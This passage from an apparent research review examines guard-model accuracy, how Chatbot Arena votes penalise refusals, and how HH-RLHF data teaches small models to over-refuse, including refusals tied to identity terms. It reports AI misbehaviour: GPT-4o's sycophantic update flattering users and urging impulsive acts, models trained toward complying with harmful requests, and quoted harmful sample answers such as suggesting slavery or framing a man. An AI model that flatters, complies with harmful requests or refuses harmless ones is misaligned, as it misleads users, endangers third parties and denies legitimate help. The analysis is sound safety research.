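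Some of the remaining error probably lies in the benchmarks. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviewed its model's apparent mistakes against its own written policy. It judged that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless messages, such as obvious exaggeration, that a benchmark had wrongly labelled harmful, but that only 3% of the false alarms were labelling errors. *GLiGuard* (2026), by contrast, argues that a notable portion of its model's false alarms deserved a flag. Both audits are decent evidence that the labels are unreliable, but neither is strong evidence about whether the benchmarks label too many messages harmful or too few, because each team was judging its own model.

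### Why benchmark scores don't carry over to a log

Benchmarks usually contain a much larger share of harmful messages than real logs do. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) reports that 233 of the 359 prompts in an Aegis test set are harmful (65%), compared with 362 of the 2,853 human-labelled messages in ToxicChat's test half (13%).

The share of harmful messages in a dataset has a large effect on precision. HaloGuard's smaller model wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts. Suppose it also catches 80% of harmful ones. On a test set with Aegis's proportions, its precision would be about 0.97. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 0.49 in a log where 5% of messages were harmful, because harmless messages would outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1. If a publisher deleted every flagged message from that log, about half of the deleted messages would be harmless.

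Publishers can raise precision by flagging only messages with high scores, though this lowers recall. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), a small classifier had a recall of 0.90 on ToxicChat but a precision of 0.54. Choosing a better threshold raised its F1 from 0.67 to 0.75. The best threshold depends on the share of harmful messages, and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) notes that developers often don't know this share.

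A publisher could estimate the tool's recall, the share of unsafe conversations it flags, by having people label a random sample that includes unflagged conversations. This would take a few days of reading and give a better estimate than any published benchmark. In the hypothetical version of LMSYS-Chat-1M, the labelers would find that about 52 of every 1,000 unflagged conversations are unsafe.

### Languages other than English

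ToxicChat is over 99% English, but about 22% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are in other languages. Many tools perform much worse outside English. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in many languages.

| Guard model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Average of 30 less common languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
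| NemoGuard | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

*SingGuard* (2026) finds that several tools flag too little in languages other than English, so their precision stays high but their recall falls sharply. A low flag rate among Arabic conversations may therefore mean only that the tool works poorly in Arabic. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, also finds the highest scores in English and calls them a "deceptive ceiling".

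Qwen3Guard's scores suggest that training can close much of this gap. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.89 for English requests and an average of 0.88 for ten Indian languages. However, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that much multilingual safety data is machine-translated from English. A tool that detects translated insults could therefore miss a local slur.

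For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated requests directly in each language instead of translating them, using the rules in 17 regional regulatory sources on AI. OpenAI's newer moderation tool, omni-moderation, caught 1% of the plainest unsafe requests. The company's open model gpt-oss-safeguard, which can read a policy before judging, caught 94% of them but also flagged 27% of the safe requests.

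The comparison is uneven because gpt-oss-safeguard was given the relevant rule with each request and the moderation tool was not. The moderation tool reached an F1 of 0.76 on RTP-LX, and it probably failed here mostly because a request can break a regulation without being toxic by OpenAI's definition. A publisher who cares about such rules needs a tool that takes them as input.

### Harm spread over several messages

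OpenAI's tool tagged LMSYS-Chat-1M one message at a time, and ToxicChat covers only opening messages, so neither deals with harm that builds up over several messages. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes a user who asks a series of narrow technical questions. Each answer is acceptable by itself, but together they explain a forbidden procedure.

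One test ran two small guard models, which read the whole conversation, on 750 conversations in which human attackers escalated step by step and 222 ordinary ones of the same length. The measure was the chance that a model rates a random harmful conversation higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695 and Qwen3Guard 0.997.

The second figure probably overstates performance on real logs. The ordinary conversations came from ShareGPT, so a tool could separate many of them from the attacks by subject, without tracking how the harm built up. Such tests are easy to get wrong. In CoSafe, the dataset that supplied the attacks, the gradual attacks all have three user messages and the comparison conversations all have one, so counting messages gives a perfect score. Mishra and colleagues noticed this and matched the lengths.

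Preference data complicates tagging because each prompt has two answers. Llama Guard 4 judges only the last speaker in the text it receives, according to *LLaVAShield* (2025). To tag a one-round Arena comparison, a publisher has to run the model three times, once for the request and once for each answer. A single tag for the whole comparison would not show whether one answer was harmful or both.

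Most tags do not cover some kinds of harm. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 68 publicly reported chatbot failures, ran them through ten moderation systems and found what they call a significant gap in protection. More than a third of the incidents they reviewed involved false or invented information, which a toxicity detector cannot detect.

### When people disagree

Precision and recall assume that each conversation has a correct label. To test this assumption, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) had 123 Americans of varied age, sex and ethnicity rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each rater answered 16 questions on topics such as physical harm, bias and product endorsements, and a conversation counted as unsafe for that rater if any answer was "yes".

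After the researchers removed 19 careless raters, about 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A safety expert also labelled every conversation and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. The expert called 30% of all conversations unsafe when most raters thought them safe, and the reverse happened in 4%.

These figures overstate the disagreement in an ordinary log, since the researchers picked provocative conversations and many everyday ones are plainly harmless. Some of the disagreement may also come from careless rating that the quality check missed. Even so, most raters would disagree with a tool that perfectly reproduced the expert's labels on about a third of these conversations. The four ToxicChat annotators agreed more, but they were colleagues working from a shared definition.

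A single yes-or-no tag doesn't show how much raters disagree. If 53 of the 104 remaining raters call one conversation unsafe and 103 call another unsafe, a majority label marks both as unsafe. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" category shows a little of this disagreement, but it marks cases where differently trained models disagreed, which may not be the cases people disagree about.

A yes-or-no tag also hides the reason for a flag. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) tested three moderation models on 258 therapy conversations. OpenAI's tool flagged 2% of the material and Google's ShieldGemma 1%, but Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "specialized advice", a category that covers medical, legal and financial guidance and is hard for therapists to avoid. Without category names, a researcher could not tell from the tags which flags to drop, and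 the same conversations would look 14 times as dangerous under Llama Guard 3 as under OpenAI's tool.

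## What users' votes teach a preference model about harmful requests

Even an accurate moderation tag shows only that a conversation was harmful, not what a preference model learns from the vote. On Chatbot Arena, the person who makes a request also judges the answers. Someone who asks how to open a neighbour's front door without a key will probably vote for the answer that explains it, and a preference model trained on that vote learns to score the explanation above a refusal. The neighbour has no vote, and neither do the site's other users, who never see the request. Votes on harmful requests can therefore favour compliance even if most users would disapprove of it.

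### How refusals fare in Arena votes

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) uses the 49,938 of 57,477 Arena comparisons in which the user sent only one message, since longer conversations might include attempts to persuade the model to change its answer. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest into five types. The classifier matched the hand labels for 88% of the answers held back for testing. The types include ethical refusals, which decline a request on grounds of safety, law or propriety; technical refusals, which decline because the model lacks something it needs, such as today's gold price; and disclaimers, which mention a concern or limitation but still attempt the task.

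| Type of answer | Number | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Against normal answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time, technical refusals 13%, and ethical disclaimers 27%, so users seem to mind a warning much less than getting no answer. The lack of an answer can't fully explain why ethical refusals won so rarely, because technical refusals don't give one either and won more often. One possible reason for the difference is that when one model can't give today's gold price, the other model's answer is often useless too.

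After adjusting for the models involved and for the length and relevance of the answers, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21, so the penalty does not come simply from weak models refusing more. An ethical refusal's chance of winning was 9 points higher when the refusal was one standard deviation longer, and 1.6 points higher with a similar increase in how closely it matched the subject of the request.

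The classifier may be less accurate on the full data than in the test. Pasch drew the hand-labelled answers from comparisons containing phrases such as "I'm sorry", so 17% of them were ethical refusals, compared with less than 3% of all answers. But if the classifier mistook some normal answers for refusals, those answers would have raised the refusals' win rate, and the true penalty would be larger than the one in the table.

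### From votes to scores

The Bradley-Terry formula turns these rates into a gap between scores. If an answer wins with probability P, its score minus its opponent's is the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P). Without ties, ethical refusals have 8 wins for every 51 losses, so

score gap = ln(8/51) ≈ −1.85

The average ethical refusal therefore scores about 1.85 points below its opponents and has a 14% chance of winning (8 out of 59). For technical refusals, the gap is about 1.06 points and the chance is 26%.

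A gap of this size can change a chatbot's behaviour a great deal. RLHF usually penalises the chatbot for drifting from how it behaved before this training, and a number called β sets the strength of the penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formula for the chatbot that training would ideally produce. Under this formula, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and by a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. A gap of 1.85 points therefore multiplies the odds of refusing by e^(−1.85/β).

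Suppose a chatbot has only two possible responses to a request, one refusal and one answer, and refuses half the time. Complete training would cut its refusals to 14% with β at 1 and to about 2% with β at 0.5.

These figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. A Bradley-Terry gap compares two answers to one prompt, whereas Pasch's rates pool thousands of prompts and opponents. Some of the opponents were refusals too, so the gap between a refusal and a normal answer is probably wider than 1.85 points. But that figure leaves out ties, which make up 41% of the votes, and counting each tie as half a win and half a loss shrinks the gap to 0.92. A preference model also takes the prompt as input, so it could learn a large penalty for refusing to tell a joke and a small one for refusing to explain how to build a bomb.

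### Chatbots trained on Arena votes

Pasch trained no preference model on the votes, so we can only infer their effect on training from the win rates. Ivison and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They used DPO to train a separate copy of Tülu 2, an open chatbot built on Meta's Llama 2, on each of 14 preference datasets. For some datasets, including the 2023 Arena votes, they also trained a preference model and used it to train the chatbot with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

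Their safety score averages two tests. ToxiGen checks for toxic text about social groups, and XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous.

| Training | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, before chat training | 32.7 | not reported |
| Tülu 2, the starting chatbot | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| 2023 Arena votes, DPO | 67.3 | 50.8 |
| 2023 Arena votes, preference model and PPO | 79.4 | 49.7 |
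| 2024 Arena votes, DPO | 58.1 | 50.7 |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF, DPO | 93.1 | 45.4 |

Training on the 2024 Arena votes undid more than half of Tülu 2's safety gain over Llama 2. No dataset other than the Arena votes lowered the safety score below 89.5. Training on the Arena votes also improved instruction following by more than six points, which helps explain why developers want them.

HH-RLHF also contains many harmful requests, yet training on it slightly raised the safety score, so harmful prompts alone are not enough to make a chatbot less safe. The two datasets probably had different effects because Anthropic's red-teamers picked the more harmful answer, which the training data treated as the worse one, while Arena users picked whichever answer they liked.

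Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because their comparison doesn't include the votes with the flagged conversations removed. A few percent of the pairs may have caused most of the damage. Or the chatbot may have learned to refuse less in general from thousands of votes against needless refusals, in which case removing the flagged conversations would not help much.

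The safety of the chatbot trained with PPO through a preference model fell by 12 points, about half as much as that of the chatbot trained with DPO on the same votes. One possible reason is that PPO rewards answers the chatbot itself writes, and a fairly safe chatbot seldom writes a toxic one. DPO makes the answers voters chose more likely, even if the chatbot would never have written them. A separate preference model may therefore reduce the hazard, though the fall in safety is still large.

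### Whether users were right to vote against refusals

A vote against a refusal is useful feedback if the request was harmless. Pasch ran OpenAI's moderation tool over the requests that models had refused on ethical grounds, and it flagged only 30% of them. The other 70% included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

| Request | Refusals | Wins | Losses | Ties | Score gap without ties |
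|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% | −1.36 |
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% | −2.06 |

Over-refusal explains only part of the penalty, since refusals of flagged requests still lost about four times as often as they won. A preference model trained only on those votes would still learn to score the average refusal well below the competing response. The moderation tool also misses harmful requests, so refusing was probably right for some of the unflagged 70%.

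Pasch concludes that users accept refusals more readily when a request is clearly harmful. The figures are consistent with this, but they could also arise because the competing model is more likely to refuse such requests too. A refusal would then be compared more often with another refusal and less often with a full answer, so it would win more often even if users disliked refusals just as much. The higher share of ties on flagged requests supports this explanation, and the comparison does not adjust for the competing model's answer.

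The differences between types of harm are even less reliable. Refusals won 17% of votes on requests flagged as hateful, 15% on illegal activity and 5% on sexual or violent content, but only 41 requests were flagged as hateful. The published win, loss and tie rates are identical for sexual and violent requests, and also for the two categories of illegal activity, which may be a copying mistake.

### What people do after a refusal

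Votes record which answer people choose when a site asks them to compare answers. Kireyev's RAW study instead measures whether a refusal changes what users do next. In two conversations from the study, the user sent Vicuna-13B the same request for a violent gangster's speech. The user left in the conversation where the model refused and continued in the one where it complied.

Exact matches like this are too rare to give a precise answer, so Kireyev's main estimate uses many more conversations. Statistical models use a request's wording and moderation score to predict how likely the chatbot is to refuse and how likely the user is to continue after a refusal or an answer. In a large sample, combining these predictions should give a sound estimate if either the refusal predictions or the continuation predictions are accurate, provided nothing else about the request affects both the refusal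 and the user's next step. The method depends heavily on WildChat's flagged conversations because it needs risky requests, which chatbots sometimes refuse and sometimes answer.

Refusals made users less likely to continue in 7 of the 13 cases with precise estimates, by 3 to 17 percentage points. Adjusting for the request changes the estimate greatly for some models. With Koala-13B, users who got a refusal were 21 points less likely to continue than those who got an answer, but after the adjustment, the estimated effect of the refusal itself was only about 3 points and could have been zero. People who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model replies. Arena votes are less prone to this confounding because both answers in a vote respond to the same request.

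Users who stay in a conversation after a refusal have not necessarily accepted it. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, which made the model try again. Of the rest, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. On a voting site, a user who does this might keep rewording a request until some model complied and then vote for that model. Pasch's single-message comparisons would leave out that vote, but a preference dataset with longer conversations could include it.

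The penalty for a refusal also depends on who is asking. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in a general sample of WildChat traffic and 2.9 points in a sample with extra risky requests. The study also doesn't separate needless refusals from justified ones, and it sets a very low threshold for counting a request as risky. The results are good evidence that refusals often drive users away, but they don't show that the chatbot should have complied.

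Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, treat the Arena votes as choices in a market. They model whether a user makes a safe or a risky request and which chatbot gives the best response, allowing for possible refusals. They find that proprietary chatbots give better responses but refuse more, so weaker open models can compete for users with risky requests. They estimate that if every chatbot had the same moderation policy, the market could become more concentrated in favour of the proprietary ones.

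Given this finding, the weaker model probably won some pairs only because the stronger one refused. A preference model trained on those votes could learn that complying matters more than answering well. Neither Kireyev nor Kireyev and Vitorino trained a preference model to test this.

### Different judges, different lessons

Developers increasingly ask a language model to choose between answers because it is cheaper than asking people. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same Arena pairs, including those with ethical refusals.

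| Judge | Wins | Losses | Ties | Score gap without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 8% | 51% | 41% | −1.85 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | −0.48 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | −0.76 |

The model judges declared fewer ties for every type of answer, so a higher win rate does not by itself show that they favour refusals. With GPT-4o, the share of ties for ethical refusals fell by 22 percentage points, and wins rose by nearly as much. For technical refusals, the share of ties fell by 25 points, but wins and losses rose by similar amounts. GPT-4o therefore seems to favour ethical refusals in particular.

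Pasch suggests that the judges reward these refusals because their developers trained them to refuse, but couldn't test this in the study. Pasch also takes no position on whether the users or the judges are right. A developer who trained a preference model on GPT-4o's choices instead of the users' votes would teach it less strongly that refusing is bad, but would also teach it OpenAI's views about when to refuse.

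People can also judge answers to requests they did not write. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 Americans made 3,840 ratings of answers that ranged from flat refusal to full compliance. The questions were neutrally worded, and the study assigned each participant a motive for each one. A participant asking for classic jokes, for example, might be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone hoping to rework the jokes to offend a particular group.

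Participants liked full compliance best, whatever their motive. Their next choice was "partial compliance", a vague answer that gives general information without usable detail and without disclosing that anything is withheld. It lowered their positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Malicious users reacted more negatively when the chatbot refused them and helped benign users than benign users did when the roles were reversed. This fits poorly with Pasch's view that people accept refusals of harmful requests more easily.

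However, the participants were playing a role, and the researchers screened every answer to make sure it contained nothing harmful. The participants' ratings therefore show little about how people would judge real instructions for a crime. Users can also mistake a deliberately vague answer for the best the chatbot could do, a drawback of partial compliance that satisfaction ratings may not reflect.

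Zheng, Hu and colleagues then had five existing reward models and GPT-4o score the same styles of answer. Partial compliance often ranked last among the refusals, and several models ranked a flat refusal first when the motive was malicious. But on a second set of questions that sounded harmful, two reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive. Ivison and colleagues had trained one of these two on a mix of six datasets that did not include the Arena votes, so a preference model can favour compliance without being trained on those votes.

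### When experts vote

The trouble may be that Arena voters are anonymous hobbyists. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,804 votes by more than 736 clinicians on answers to medical questions. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy. For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers could check each vote against the same clinician's ratings of both answers.

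The clinician rated the chosen answer less harmless than the rejected one in only 4.0% of these comparisons. The two answers had the same harmlessness rating in 42.0%, and the chosen answer was safer in the remaining 54.0%. The paper combines the first two groups and reports that 46.0% of votes carried no positive signal about harmlessness, though many of the equal ratings may come from pairs in which both answers were safe. The votes rarely contradicted the clinicians' own safety judgments, but they left out much of what the ratings contained.

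A high rank also does not mean that a model is safe. Clinicians preferred OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B most, but it had the highest rate of harmlessness failures in the comparison, at 18.0%. Their second choice, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a rate of 7.2%. The models did not all respond to the same cases, so these rates are weak evidence about which model is safer, but they are better evidence that a ranking based on votes needs a separate safety check.

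Length, clarity and completeness strongly influenced the votes, and predicted them slightly better than the ratings for accuracy and harmlessness did. Refusals explained almost none of the voting, but they were rare in the data, and doctors asking about patients seldom request information a chatbot should withhold. The study therefore suggests that a well-presented answer can win even when it is no safer, which is a different hazard from the one on the Arena. Elhassan and colleagues changed the ranking of models by reversing votes that conflicted with the safety or accuracy ratings, but they did not train a preference model on either the original or the altered votes.

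### Recovering a shared concern for safety

Crowd preferences can teach safety if people who disagree about other things all dislike the same dangers. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) show mathematically when this works. They model each user's reward for a sequence of actions, such as a robot's movements, as a personal part that depends on the user's goals, minus a shared penalty K for every unsafe step.

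If a sequence has L steps and a user's personal goals add or subtract at most m points per step, those goals can make the scores of two sequences differ by at most 2Lm points. If the safety penalty K is larger than that, every user prefers any safe sequence to any unsafe one. With 10 steps and at most 1 point per step, a penalty of 21 is enough. Lin and Brown prove that a single preference model trained on unlimited votes of this kind will score every safe sequence above every unsafe one, even without separate safety labels.

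They also built a method that learns the behaviours different users prefer and combines them to do a new task. In six simulated control environments, it reduced safety violations to an average of 2% or 3% of the level reached by training on the task alone. It also earned over 90% of the reward of a system that had access to the true safety rules. The researchers generated all the preferences from formulas, and when they flipped some of the labels at random, safety got worse. Their language test had only one question and three types of answer, and its simulated users always preferred a safe answer to a harmful one.

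The proof is sound, but its main assumption probably fails for harmful requests on the Arena. Someone who asks for a racist joke doesn't treat the joke as a danger that outweighs everything else they want. Another of Lin and Brown's theorems, which is closer to the Arena's situation, shows that if one group casts a large enough share of the votes, the preference model's ranking matches that group's ranking completely. People who want an answer cast most of the votes on harmful requests, so adding more voters like them would not fix the problem. The assumption would be more plausible if people other than the requester judged the answers, especially people the answers might harm.

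### User feedback in ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Users' approval had helped cause the change. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT. The company initially believed that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The post also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

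The case is only partly comparable to training on Arena votes. A thumbs-up rates one answer instead of choosing between two, and flattery differs from help with a crime. OpenAI also changed several things at once and did not report how much of the damage came from the feedback buttons. But the cause OpenAI suspects, that users reward answers they like, also applies to the Arena.

A trial with a small number of users did not reveal the problem before launch. They seemed to like the update, and OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems of this kind even when user trials look good.

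## What harm labels teach a preference model

Users' votes tend to reward compliance with harmful requests, so a developer who wants a safe chatbot needs someone to judge harm directly. The crowdworkers who red-teamed Anthropic's models did this by picking the more harmful of two answers. A preference model trained on their choices can learn which answer is less harmful, but not whether either one was acceptable.

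### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose someone asks how to break into a car and both answers give real instructions, but one is vaguer. A worker marks the detailed answer as more harmful, so the vague one counts as preferred. A preference model could score the vague answer 2 and the detailed one 1, or it could score them −4 and −5. Either way, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73% probability that the vague answer is preferred, and the training penalty is 0.31. Training on this pair therefore doesn't favour the second set of scores, even if the developer wants every unacceptable answer to score below zero.

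A label on each answer records whether that answer is safe, which a comparison alone does not. One way to use the labels is to treat 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) as the probability that an answer with score s is safe. Suppose annotators mark both sets of instructions as unsafe. Scores of 2 and 1 imply that the answers have an 88% and a 73% chance of being safe, and the total penalty for the two labels is 3.44. If the scores are −4 and −5, the chances fall to 2% and 1%, and the penalty to 0.02. Training on the labels as well as the comparison therefore pushes both scores below zero and keeps their order. The cost model in Safe RLHF works on the same principle.

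A "both bad" vote on the Arena could do something similar. If the voter means that neither answer reaches zero, the vote is about 3% likely when the answers score 2 and 1, and about 98% likely when they score −4 and −5. But the vote doesn't record what was bad about the answers. Someone who asks for a racist joke and gets two refusals may well vote "both bad", and a preference model trained on that vote would learn that refusals are unacceptable.

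RLHF can work without a zero point because it depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 6 to the score of every possible answer would not change the chatbot. The rank of a good refusal does matter, and a preference model can learn to put it first without any absolute label if other pairs compare good refusals with harmful instructions. If most pairs contain two harmful answers, the model has little evidence of where the refusal belongs, so a dataset of relative labels needs enough pairs that include an acceptable answer.

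### What Anthropic's preferred answers contain

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) measured that supply in HH-RLHF. The researchers randomly sampled about 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations in the red-teaming half and sorted them into three groups. Each conversation ended with the answer that the dataset records as the less harmful one.

| Category | Share | Example |
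|---|---|---|
| Acceptable: the model refuses for safety reasons or explains what is wrong | 11.8% | A user calls old people a burden, and the model replies that this sounds unfair |
| Unhelpful: the model fails to understand or produces nonsense | 44.5% | A user wants a list of perverse words, and the model writes a placeholder instead of a word |
| Harmful: the model goes along with the request or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% | A user wants to pay a worker off the books, and the model suggests buying a slave |

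In one pair, a user claiming to be a detective wants to pin a murder on a homeless man. The preferred answer asks whether the user has any homeless friends he could choose instead. The rejected answer suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The worker's choice is reasonable, but a chatbot that learned to write the preferred answer would still help to frame someone.

The share of conversations in each category is more reliable than the individual labels. The researchers labeled the conversations themselves, and most conversations had only one reader. When they labeled 400 conversations a second time, agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The totals in each category were still close, at 184 and 183 for unhelpful, 162 and 170 for harmful, and 54 and 60 for acceptable. The second set adds up to 413 instead of 400, so at least one figure must be wrong,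 but an error of that size would not change the overall pattern.

The 11.8% probably understates the share of good answers somewhat, because some red-teaming prompts were harmless and the three categories have no obvious place for a good answer to a harmless question. For example, one worker asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup, and another asked whether time only flows forward.

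Much of the rest follows from how Anthropic collected the data. The conversations continued from the worse answer, and the models of the time often could not produce anything better. A dataset with absolute labels can have the same problem. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, 45% of the preferred answers in BeaverTails are harmful by that dataset's own labels. But a developer can use those labels to find the harmful answers and decide what to do with them.

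### Training small models on the data

Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three small open models on the data: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They picked older models without extensive safety training so that any caution would come from the dataset. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers and then went through DPO. One version used only the helpfulness half and another used the full dataset. A third used a filtered dataset that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then generated 25 answers to each of the 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest.

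| Model | Training data | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 61.2% | 33.7% | 27.5 |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 49.2% | 23.2% | 26.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 1.4% | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 44.2% | 16.0% | 28.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 39.3% | 17.2% | 22.2 |
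| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 62.5% | 26.0% | 36.6 |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 59.3% | 21.4% | 37.9 |

The red-teaming half clearly taught the models to refuse, but they also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe prompts. Some of these were probably not real refusals. The researchers detected refusals by searching for key phrases such as "I'm sorry", which would also match "I'm sorry, I don't understand the question", the reply Pythia gave when asked how to terminate a contract. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the answers from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset and in 0.1% from the version trained only on helpfulness.

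This is to be expected, since 44.5% of the preferred answers that the researchers sampled from the red-teaming half were failures. Workers sensibly preferred a confused reply to instructions for a robbery because it was less harmful, and the models learned to sound confused. The first stage of training, imitation, made this worse because it treats the preferred answer as good, although the worker had said only that it was better than the other one.

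Still, the models learned to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones to some degree. If they had merely been confused and apologised at random, they would have refused both equally often, but they refused the unsafe ones 27 to 37 percentage points more often. The researchers also used a classifier to detect toxic text in the models' continuations of toxic passages. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 54% to 16% for GPT-2, and from 65% to 44% and from 60% to 49% for the other two models. This test doesn't rely on key phrases, but a confused reply would pass it too.

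Bai and colleagues got better results from their own data. Their preference models far outperformed plain language models at picking the better answer in a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Chatbots trained on both the helpfulness and harmlessness data were very helpful, and much less harmful than those trained on the helpfulness data alone.

The two sets of results are compatible. Anthropic's largest models had 52 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as Pythia 2.8B, and larger models learned to balance the two halves better. Anthropic also fine-tuned its chatbots only with reinforcement learning, without first training them to imitate preferred answers. A preference model can learn from a pair of bad answers that one is worse, and the chatbot never has to copy either. Bai and colleagues warn that work on small models alone can mislead, because RLHF reduced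 the general abilities of their small models but improved those of their large ones.

The audit's experiment is therefore good evidence that this dataset can teach over-refusal, but it is a poor guide to how much over-refusal a modern model would learn. Anthropic's early chatbots were also too cautious, so making a model larger does not remove the problem by itself.

### Refusals that depend on who is mentioned

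Over-refusal was much more common for prompts that mentioned some groups than for others. Chehbouni and colleagues took the 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination, half of them safe, and substituted each of the 50 identity terms into every prompt, which gave 2,500 prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% of those with "older".

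The likely reason is where these words appear in the training data. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-teaming half, where workers were trying to provoke racist answers. "Old", "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpfulness half. A model can reduce its training penalty by treating the name of a group as a sign of danger, because group names often did signal danger in this dataset.

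The filtered dataset tested this explanation. The filter removed only about 4% of the training pairs, reducing them from 160,800 to 154,076. Models trained on the filtered data refused fewer safe prompts for almost every identity term. On XSTest as a whole, however, GPT-2's refusal rate fell by 11 points on safe prompts but also by 12 points on unsafe ones. Pythia became worse at distinguishing safe prompts from unsafe ones, and OPT barely changed.

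These results fit the explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that a model trained on fewer red-teaming pairs refuses less whatever the pairs are about. The filter probably removed mostly red-teaming pairs, up to 16% of that half. Removing the same number of red-teaming pairs at random would have distinguished the two explanations. Chehbouni and colleagues don't present the filtered dataset as an improvement. Adding harmless questions about the same groups may work better, since a model would then learn that a mention of Hispanic people doesn't indicate danger.

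In a related result, Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made Anthropic's models write more positively about every racial and religious group, but did not remove the differences in sentiment between groups.

Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 influential papers that cite Anthropic's work. About half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and these papers tend to describe it as a loss of helpfulness that safety requires. The trade-off is real when a user asks for a detailed answer about how to kill someone. But refusing a harmless question because it mentions Hispanic people makes nobody safer, so at least part of the apparent trade-off comes from poor data.

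### How few pairs contrast a safe answer with a harmful one

The most useful pair for safety training has a safe preferred answer and a harmful rejected one. When Feng and colleagues filtered the 161,000 pairs in HH-RLHF with Llama Guard 3, only 1,300 met this condition, but about 118,000 of the pairs come from the helpfulness subset, which was not about harm.

The remaining 42,500 pairs come from red-teaming, and 1,300 is still only 3% of them. The audit suggests that roughly 24,000 of the 42,500 have a preferred answer that is acceptable or merely unhelpful. In most of those, Llama Guard must have labeled either the preferred answer harmful or the rejected one safe. Some pairs do contain two confused answers. Llama Guard 3 probably also missed a lot of harm, since it did poorly on other conversations where people escalated gradually.

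Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used a different judge and got a very different count. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, they had GPT-4o-mini label the answers in two sets of pairs, one from PKU-SafeRLHF and the other from single-exchange conversations in HH-RLHF.

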